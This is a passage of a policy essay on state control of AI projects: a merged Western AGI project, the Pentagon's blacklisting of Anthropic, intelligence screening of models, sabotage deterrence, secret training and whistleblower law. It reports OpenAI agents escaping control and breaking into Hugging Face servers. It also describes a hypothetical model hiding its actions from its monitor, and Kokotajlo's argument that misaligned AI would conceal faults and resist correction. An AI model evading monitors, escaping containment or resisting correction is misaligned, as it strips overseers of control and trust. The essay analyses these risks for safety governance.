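The proposals tend to combine a single national project with security-service control, but either could happen without the other. Civilians could run a national project, and security officers could move into several competing companies. Merging the companies into one project would affect safety review whoever ran it.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out the trade-offs of merging Western projects into one. A company that fears a rival will launch first has a reason to skip tests, and a merger would remove that fear among Western companies. The gain might be modest, because teams inside one project can also race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power might give the United States a bigger lead and so more time to pause, but it might also prompt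 China to merge its own projects and speed up. A government that had founded a project to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop.

However, a merger would remove the outsiders best able to check the work. Competitors have the technical knowledge to spot malpractice and a motive to expose it, and they sometimes compete on safety. In 2026, OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators only after Anthropic had done so, which supports the claim about competing on safety.

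The single project would also be more powerful than any one company and closer to the government. Its designers could build in checks and balances, but Forethought points out that these would depend on policy, and leaders can reverse policy more easily than they can escape competition. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has been down to one member since 2025, is an example of such a reversal.

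A single project could probably afford better security and would have fewer systems to defend. But it would also be a more tempting target and might provoke more serious attacks, possibly before its defences were ready.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AI projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note and warns against confidence in either direction. That caution is right, because the argument depends on how the US and Chinese governments would react to a merger that has never happened.

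### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first open clash between the American military and an AI company was over how the military could use the company's model, not over theft. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the talks failed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The designation bars defence contractors from using the company's products in their military work. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March 2026, four days after announcing the decision, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

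He had relied on two laws, and the courts split. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on one designation and found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two rulings depended on whether each law required bad intent. The California judge held that the first law applied only to a company with bad intentions, and the appeals court did not dispute this. But the appeals court's majority read the second law as not requiring bad intent, so it was enough that Claude might fail the military during an operation. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible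 military operation would violate its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree. As of 20 November the court had not decided, so the second designation remained in force.

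That day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended the blacklisting on television, saying that weapons developers could not depend on software whose terms forbid weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is a fair reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else but a weaker one for stopping contractors from using Claude, especially since the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, kept working with Anthropic. The military itself reportedly used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

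Seventeen former national security officials sided with Anthropic in a 20 October brief. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

Anthropic's limits governed how a customer could use its models, and the Pentagon had not asked the company to stop looking for dangers in them. But officials had punished the company for saying no, even though there had been no attack. Another company that found a serious fault in a model the military wanted would now have reason to hesitate before withholding it.

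### Early access for intelligence agencies

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. Companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models*. The NSA sets a classified threshold for which models qualify, after consulting civilian cybersecurity officials. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement.

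Officials had considered stricter rules. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that the administration had discussed mandatory approval before settling on a voluntary scheme. Officials became more concerned in April, when Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Agencies wanted to use such models to find weaknesses in their own networks, but feared that future models would help attackers.

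By late June OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models and the White House was pressing Meta to join, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). The White House finalised its framework for testing models' hacking abilities in early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, Anton Leicht complains that the administration refused to publish a long-awaited framework, apparently this one.

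The scheme may be less voluntary than it looks. Leicht describes several difficult rounds of negotiation in which Anthropic had to show officials how the safeguards on its Fable 5 model worked before the officials accepted the model's release. The government also has a say in which partners get early access to a model. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that officials could use this against companies in conflict with the administration, and the Anthropic blacklisting makes this concern credible.

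The screening gives safety review outside testers whose knowledge of hacking few companies can match. But it happens shortly before release, too late to catch a failure like OpenAI's, which occurred during training. The threshold is also classified, so the public cannot judge it. And the NSA is an unusual safety tester because it spies on foreign networks and may want to keep a dangerous hacking ability.

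### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred name for AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the American intelligence agencies. Clayton had held that job for only two months. He is a corporate lawyer who once headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

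The Super Intelligence Force is a task force that coordinates federal policy and will write a report, but it does not run AI laboratories. Its three vice chairs are Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Other members include Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Most of these people do not come from intelligence agencies, so it would be an exaggeration to say that those agencies have taken over AI policy.

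The force has 120 days to report, so its deadline would fall around the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The White House can extend the force's work or hand it to a permanent agency. Officials said industry would remain the main manager of AI risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The reported charter covers cyberattacks, biological threats, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible drawbacks of overregulation.

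Under the same charter, the force will consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a duty could be a real gain for safety, given how late OpenAI was in telling Australia what its agents had done. The benefit would depend largely on who received the reports, since an intelligence office might classify them, while a civilian regulator could warn the public.

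Clayton has emphasised speed. "The risk of not being first is high," he told *The Wall Street Journal*, arguing that the leading country can deal better with the dangers. Critics in Congress object that the force has little authority behind it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to work with Clayton's. It includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, and is meant to coordinate AI prosecutions and protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's six functions. They do not include vetting the staff of AI companies, but they bring police and counterintelligence officials into regular contact with AI policy.

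### Chinese limits on AI researchers

China appears to have gone further than the United States in restricting individuals. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. Officials feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that the Americans would detain them as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. *The Information* reported soon after that the parent company of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was holding some employees' passports.

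Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, and neither concerned a researcher who had raised a safety problem. The likely harm to safety is indirect. A researcher who must account for every foreign meeting has less chance to learn that a laboratory abroad has found the same fault he has, and more reason not to describe it. Aschenbrenner wanted Americans to face similar limits on leaving, but the US government has not publicly imposed them so far.

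### Who should hold the control

American officials have a reasonable case for some control. A thief who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and a model that finds thousands of software flaws can endanger hospitals and power grids that never agreed to the risk. Companies cannot easily defend themselves against a hostile intelligence service, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that they cannot always contain their own agents. These risks justify guarding the weights and testing the models, but they do not by themselves justify limiting whom a safety researcher may talk to.

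Leicht accepts the dangers but thinks governments will take control whatever anyone says. He argues that they failed to stop the spread of encryption because software can get past any barrier, but that AI is easier to control because it depends on large data centres, scarce chips and nervous investors. AI companies also need the government's goodwill. He expects control to grow through informal requests that developers are too worried to refuse, until it rests with intelligence agencies or political appointees. They could then use advanced AI to monitor everyone else's AI development, which would make their control hard to undo.

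Leicht wants to divide control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside organisations. Security hawks could object that this spreads secrets among more people and slows decisions. The history of the American weapons plants mostly supports Leicht, since Congress was able to restore the Safety Board's access after 2018. But the Board's empty seats show that formally dividing control has limits.

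The arrangements in late 2026 fall short of what he proposes. Civilian agencies have seats on the Super Intelligence Force and a consulting role in screening models. No member of Congress is among the force's reported members, and outside evaluators such as METR work inside the companies only on terms the companies have agreed to.

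## What an attacked AI project would probably do

Some strategists expect states to sabotage one another's AI projects, so an AI developer may have to rebuild after an attack. The developer would probably spread its computers over several sites, as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is considering now that Iranian drones have hit data centres there. The largest sites use too much electricity to hide easily, but the developer could hide its staff, code and test results, which safety review mostly depends on.

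No state is publicly known to have attacked an AI project to stop it, so this section is a forecast. It is based on how data centres are engineered, what weapons programs did after attacks, and arguments about secrecy that the events of 2026 only partly support.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that the first state to control superintelligence might dominate all the others and even escape nuclear deterrence. Its rivals would not trust promises of restraint, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A state that expected this would hesitate to try. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured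 destruction.

Under MAIM, a state strikes first to disable a project it fears, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. The MAIM proposal's main example of a project worth stopping is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, describes the proposed escalation. A state would begin with covert sabotage and could go on to open cyberattacks, physical strikes and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the other side a chance to back down.

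The paper also proposed measures to keep this standoff from turning into war. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not accept. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparing a bid for dominance. They would also verify where advanced chips were and allow AI-assisted inspections of the data centres. The threat of sabotage would give each side leverage to demand this transparency.

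### Would the threat make projects more open?

Several critics expect projects to hide or scatter instead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, suggest that a developer could use underground data centres, spread training over many sites, or move it elsewhere after an attack. They also sketch a strategy for the United States to resist MAIM, partly by making it hard for an enemy to judge how far American AI had advanced. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

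In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold expects both sides to adopt extreme secrecy and intensive counterespionage. Arnold adds that a state might spread false information to make its AI seem less advanced. That would be especially bad for safety review, since a government could hardly mislead its rivals about a model's abilities while telling its own public the truth.

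MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can restore a copy saved before the damage. MIRI estimates that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the essay's war games, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. A few games are weak evidence, but if their results hold in practice, an attacked project would usually survive and have to decide how to protect itself.

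Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and that defending a project thoroughly would take time and money away from research. A state that defended its project this way while refusing inspections would also confirm its rivals' suspicions and give them grounds to go further. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would start by spying on one another and could later agree to formal verification, because a state that fears a rival's project has a strong reason to want inspections.

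The essay compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. That comparison weakens the essay's case for transparency, because IAEA inspectors lost access to Iran's most important sites after the strikes of June 2025. A possible reply is that a threat may still encourage openness before anyone carries it out, but the essay hardly considers what a project would do after an attack.

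Deterrence could also affect the AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that competing states would want systems that strongly favour their own side and police their rivals. If that made the systems more inclined to seek power, people could lose control of them more easily. This is speculative, but if it happened, safety reviewers would have more to look for just as they were losing access.

### The data centres hit in the Iran war

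On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel renewed their attacks on Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Fortune's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), the drone strikes were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres.

Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was meant to identify how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military used Amazon's cloud to run Claude for some intelligence tasks, but those tasks probably did not run in the Gulf. According to researchers cited in a Georgia Tech analysis, cloud companies must keep American military data in the United States or on military bases unless they get special permission.

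Iran's later threats and claims had similar motives. On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards threatened 18 companies over their suspected support for American intelligence operations, communications and AI (Asia Society). Two days later the Guards said they had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain in response to the killing of Iranians (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026). State media described another strike in Bahrain as retaliation for the bombing of a nuclear plant under construction (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*).

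Iran was therefore punishing companies it accused of helping its enemies, and perhaps trying to disrupt that help. It did not claim to be preventing anyone from building more capable AI. The first strikes mainly disrupted ordinary businesses, including banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service. Stargate UAE, an AI data centre near Abu Dhabi, was a far better target for stopping AI development, and it was under construction a few kilometres from the area at risk. An executive at a state AI company said that work there had never stopped, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*.

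Covert sabotage would be harder to rule out. A developer could mistake it for an equipment failure, or recognise it and say nothing to avoid alarming investors.

The Gulf strikes still show how owners respond when data centres become targets. Amazon divides each region into separate zones, so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop the others. But the drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. In September Amazon still could not restore service in Bahrain and parts of the UAE. It said it had run out of ways to recover data that customers in Bahrain had not already moved.

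That month, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus around Stargate (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The UAE had planned one huge site, but *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a network of smaller, hardened sites instead. The plan was still not final in late October, according to *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (EnterpriseAM, 2026).

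This would be dispersal in response to an attack, with no reported attempt to hide the work or put a security service in charge of it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which is to make the country's AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint. A developer with spare computers elsewhere has less need to keep everything secret.

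### What a project could hide

The first phase of Stargate UAE will draw 200 megawatts and the finished data centre 1 gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Nearly all of this power turns into heat. Moving the computers underground would not do much to hide them, because the cooling system would still have to release the heat, and satellites with infrared sensors could look for it. The builders would also need large power connections and a steady supply of advanced chips, both of which leave records. Iraq hid power lines when it dispersed its enrichment plants, but hiding power lines would not disguise this much heat.

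A developer could split a gigawatt among twenty sites of 50 megawatts. Each site would still use about as much electricity as 40,000 American homes, but it could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre. Satellite images might show every building but not which ones were training a dangerous model. Training would be slower, because computers training one model must constantly exchange data, and long distances slow that exchange. Better methods of distributed training could reduce the slowdown.

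An AI project's weights, code and staff are much easier to move than its data centres. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The code takes up far less space. A research team of 150 people could work on one floor of an office building and use the data centres remotely. An AI developer could therefore scatter its machines and still keep its best people together, as the managers at Peenemünde had tried to do.

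After an attack, the buildings that house the computers would probably remain visible, while the researchers and their results became secret. A safety reviewer needs those results, the logs of what the AI agents did, and a chance to question the people who trained them. The inspections proposed under MAIM might not provide these, since they would mainly check where the chips were and what kind of work they were being used for. Like IAEA safeguards inspectors, MAIM inspectors could find full compliance at a site with a serious safety problem.

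### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that companies may hide their most capable systems even without an attack. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he argues that a company that builds AGI will fear public anger, faster competitors and a government shutdown, so it will tell only its leaders, its security staff and a few teams.

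A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts because each one might leak. Kokotajlo expects company leaders to tell the president about the project early, partly to protect themselves. If someone later exposed it, the president would already be in on the secret and would see that person as a traitor.

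The AI would make the project easier to keep secret, because it would do research that once needed many people. Kokotajlo contrasts this with two earlier Google projects, a censored search engine for China and work on drone footage for the Pentagon, which both leaked and drew employee protests. A project with fewer employees would also have fewer people who could object.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AI that does not have the goals its developers intended, although the people in charge believe it does. Some such faults would lead the AI to hide them or resist correction. Once the AI was more capable than its developers and had wide access to their systems, a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo gives rough odds for the different outcomes, but they add up to 95 percent and include a category he does not define, so they should carry little weight. He also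 says he is not confident in the overall argument.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with several colleagues, illustrates his argument. In the story, a small committee must decide whether to keep using an AI that the company's researchers distrust. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the developers regain control of the AI, but a handful of people gain enormous power. The story is not evidence for the argument, because the writers chose what happened.

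### How his premises look in late 2026

Kokotajlo guesses that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appears internally. The Hugging Face incident suggests a similar delay for bad news, since OpenAI published its full account three months after its agents had first reached the internet. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). If this unproven allegation is true, outsiders were unaware of many such incidents, even at a fairly open company.

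However, outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so his picture of a closed circle is less accurate than it would have been a year earlier. But there are only a few of them, and an attack would give either company a respectable reason to make them leave.

Kokotajlo worries that a few leaders will see the warnings and dismiss them, but by OpenAI's account, word of the agents' message board did not reach the responsible leaders in time. Information that doesn't reach leaders can be as dangerous as bad judgment, and more secrecy would probably keep more of it from them. Companies and the White House also haven't always cooperated as he predicted. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and the two have fought in open court. But he was describing a secret project, and a company that depended on the government to protect it from attack might be much less willing to sue.

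His claim about AI replacing people is still mostly a forecast. The leading laboratories employ about 14,000 to 17,000 people, if Jasmine Wang's guess about the employees' open letter is right. But a small fraction of them could be enough to train the most dangerous model. AI is also taking over some of the checking, as it did in METR's investigation of OpenAI.

### Does publicity feed racing and theft?

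Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race and reward whoever cut corners on safety. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expects the Chinese government to learn the main facts by spying, whether or not the American public knows them. This happened during the Manhattan Project, when Stalin learned about the work through spies while most of Congress did not know about it.

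Arnold's view that rivals will find out anyway is weaker than it looks. He recalls that senior American officials said they were surprised when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, so even a powerful intelligence service can miss a rival's progress. He thinks China can track American progress more easily because American laboratories are so poorly guarded. But an attack would lead those laboratories to improve their security, and the more it improved, the more a rival would learn from a public announcement.

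Under MAIM, an enemy could also use an announcement to decide when to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that secrecy can also provoke an attack, because a state that cannot see its rival's progress may assume the worst and strike too early. Both effects are hard to measure, and which risk is greater probably depends on what the developer announces. A rival learns less about how to build a model from a warning that it has deceived its testers than from a description of its training method.

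Kokotajlo would keep the weights away from terrorists but tell the public what the latest systems can do, and let outside scientists study them and criticise the company's safety case. He admits that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, but thinks the extra scrutiny is worth it. The theft of weights is a reason not to publish everything, but he does not propose that.

### A project cut from 1,050 people to 150

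To see how a smaller staff could affect safety review, suppose a developer employs 1,000 researchers and 50 safety staff. After an attack, security officers clear 150 of these 1,050 people to continue and move the rest to other work. The model has a dangerous flaw, and each person has the same chance, p, of noticing and reporting it.

If each of n people independently has a chance p of noticing and reporting the flaw, the chance that all of them miss it or keep quiet is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

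| Chance per person (p) | Chance that someone among 1,050 reports it | Chance that someone among 150 reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | more than 99.9% | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 65% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1.5% |

The cut matters least for an obvious flaw, but even if each person had a 1 in 100 chance of reporting it, the group of 150 would fail to report it more than one time in five. At 1 in 10,000, the cut lowers the chance of a report almost sevenfold. At 1 in 1,000, each of the 150 would have to become seven times as likely to report the flaw to make up for the cut. Some improvement is plausible, since the developer would keep its best people and a small team may understand the whole system better.

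The chance of a report also depends on who stays. Suppose a researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the flaw and a member of the safety staff has a 1 in 50 chance. The full project then has an 87 percent chance of a report. If the 150 who stay include seven safety staff, roughly the same proportion as before, the chance falls to 25 percent. If they include all 50, it falls only to 67 percent. A security officer who removes safety staff as inessential could therefore lower the chance of a report more than a cut of that size has to.

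These figures are too optimistic, because people who work together tend to make the same mistakes. If there is a 30 percent chance that everyone shares a belief that hides the flaw, adding colleagues cannot raise the chance of a report above 70 percent. With p at 1 in 1,000, the large project's chance drops from 65 to 46 percent and the small one's from 14 to 10 percent. Vetting could make shared errors more likely by selecting people with similar backgrounds. At Oak Ridge, a visitor, Segrè, saw the danger in the uranium solution that the staff had missed.

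Fear also lowers p for everyone at once. Suppose the 1 in 1,000 figure combines a 1 in 500 chance of noticing the flaw with an even chance of then reporting it. If an arrest or a dismissal cuts the chance of reporting to one in ten, the chance that someone in the small project reports the flaw falls from 14 percent to 3 percent, even without any shared errors. Objectors would also be easier to single out, because a protest letter signed at the 8 to 10 percent rate that Wang guessed for the laboratories would have only 12 to 15 names in the small project.

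The developer might try to make up for having fewer human reviewers by using thousands of AI reviewers. But copies of the same model will tend to miss the same things, so in the formula they may count as little more than one extra person. If they are copies of the model under review, they may also have the flaw they are supposed to find.

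## How safety review could be kept inside a secret AI project

A secret AI project could keep much of its safety review if it had reviewers who held clearances, understood the models, did not answer to the project's managers and could stop a training run. The clearance is the weak point of almost every such design, because whoever can withdraw it can remove the reviewer. After an attack, security officers would have a motive to withdraw clearances and a justification that others would accept.

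American law already lets an employee of a classified project take a concern to an inspector general and to Congress. That process is slow, and if the project punishes her, she has weaker remedies than California gives some employees of AI companies. Neither the federal process nor the California law lets an employee stop the work while others consider her report.

### What an employee of an AI company may report

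Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, and many AI dangers are not yet illegal. In 2024, Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection.

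California narrowed this gap in September 2025 with a law known as SB 53. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

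The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company, update them monthly on any investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several weaknesses in the law. It is unclear how many employees the law covers, and the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee can also sue for damages. Contractors, whom companies often hire to test models, have no protection. Legislators removed them from the bill before passing it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The list of people to whom an employee may report a catastrophic risk does not include journalists or outside evaluators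 such as METR. An employee who tells an embedded evaluator more than her company allows therefore cannot count on SB 53 to protect her.

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 is broader in some ways. It covers contractors, former staff and relatives who might suffer retaliation, and it protects people who go public if official channels fail or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports of violations of the act. But the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security. Staff on a classified European project would therefore lack most of these protections.

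US Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would cover contractors as well as current and former employees. It would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the danger broke no law. Workers who proved retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The advocacy group AIWI wants Congress to add protection for people who go public after other channels have failed.

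The bill had not passed by early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Grassley's bill may have been one of them. If it does not become law before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

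### What changes when the work is classified

If the federal government took over an engineer's project, she could lose much of her protection under California law even if her job stayed the same. SB 53 does not count the federal government's lawful activity as a catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Her rights would then depend largely on which agency ran the project.

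In an intelligence agency, she could use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. It lets employees and contractors bring an "urgent concern" to Congress, but they must first take it to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects her complaint, she may approach the committees herself, but only after notifying the agency head and following his instructions for contacting them securely.

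A mere difference of opinion about public policy does not count as an urgent concern. A manager could try to describe a dispute over the risk of a training run as a policy disagreement.

Agency heads have also withheld complaints. In 2019 Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, at first kept from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general had found it credible and urgent, but Justice Department lawyers argued that it did not concern an intelligence activity. Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent. Presidents can still dismiss inspectors general. In 2020 Trump removed the one who had handled the Ukraine complaint, and in January 2025 he removed about 17 others.

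The 1998 act did not forbid retaliation against whistleblowers. President Obama forbade it by directive in 2012, Congress wrote a similar ban into law in 2014, and in 2018 it extended the ban to employees of intelligence contractors. Employees still cannot enforce the ban in court. They can appeal to a panel of inspectors general, which can recommend a remedy but not order one.

The same ban covers revoking a clearance in retaliation, but it is hard to enforce. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, and courts have rarely questioned such decisions since. An engineer who loses her clearance cannot enter the building or read the evidence for her own complaint.

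If the Pentagon or the Energy Department ran the project outside the intelligence agencies, a contractor's employee would have stronger remedies. She could report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to a member of Congress, and sue if her employer punished her for it. The contractor laws that allow this do not apply to intelligence agencies, according to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors*. They also create no new right to disclose classified information, so she would have to find a recipient cleared to hear the details.

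FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* reports on an order that Trump signed on 20 November 2026. Contractors must tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and must withhold whatever the White House considers privileged. The order's stated reason is that agencies will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if it may reach Congress. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, called the order "clearly unconstitutional". The order leaves employees' own rights unchanged, but it gives companies that could lose their contracts a new reason to discourage staff from talking to Congress.

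Congress has been slow to strengthen those rights. On 30 November the House postponed a bipartisan bill on contractor whistleblowers, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

### One report by both routes

Suppose an engineer finds that a model in training has been hiding some of its actions from the software that monitors it. Her manager looks at the evidence and decides to continue the run because it is behind schedule.

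In a Californian company, she can report the deception anonymously through the internal channel or go straight to the attorney general. If it materially increases a catastrophic risk, it counts as a critical safety incident even though nobody has been hurt, and the company must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that the office has no clear power to make a company change course, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law. If the company fires her, a judge can order it to take her back while her case continues, but has no such power to halt the training run on her behalf.

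In a project run by an intelligence agency, the same engineer goes to the inspector general, who will probably need to find an expert with a clearance before judging her evidence. The committees may hear of her evidence three weeks later. They can summon the project's leaders and threaten its budget, but they cannot order the run to stop. Meanwhile, security officers may ask why she copied the monitoring records and can suspend her clearance while they investigate.

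Both routes would have been too slow to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board on 27 June 2026. A complaint filed that day by the classified route could have taken until 18 July to reach Congress, five days after the break-in ended. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's servers, and the message board might not have qualified as a critical safety incident. Whistleblower law can help expose a bad decision and protect the person who reveals it, but someone closer to the work has to be able to stop a dangerous run.

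### Seven safety features for a government project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes features meant to provide that power. She assumes the US government has merged AGI development into one project under its control, but doesn't say whether it should. She draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

She promises four priorities but names only three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to make smarter-than-human AI behave as intended. It should remain able to abandon the race if the evidence shows it cannot build AGI safely. And it should plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds. Seven features are meant to put these priorities into practice.

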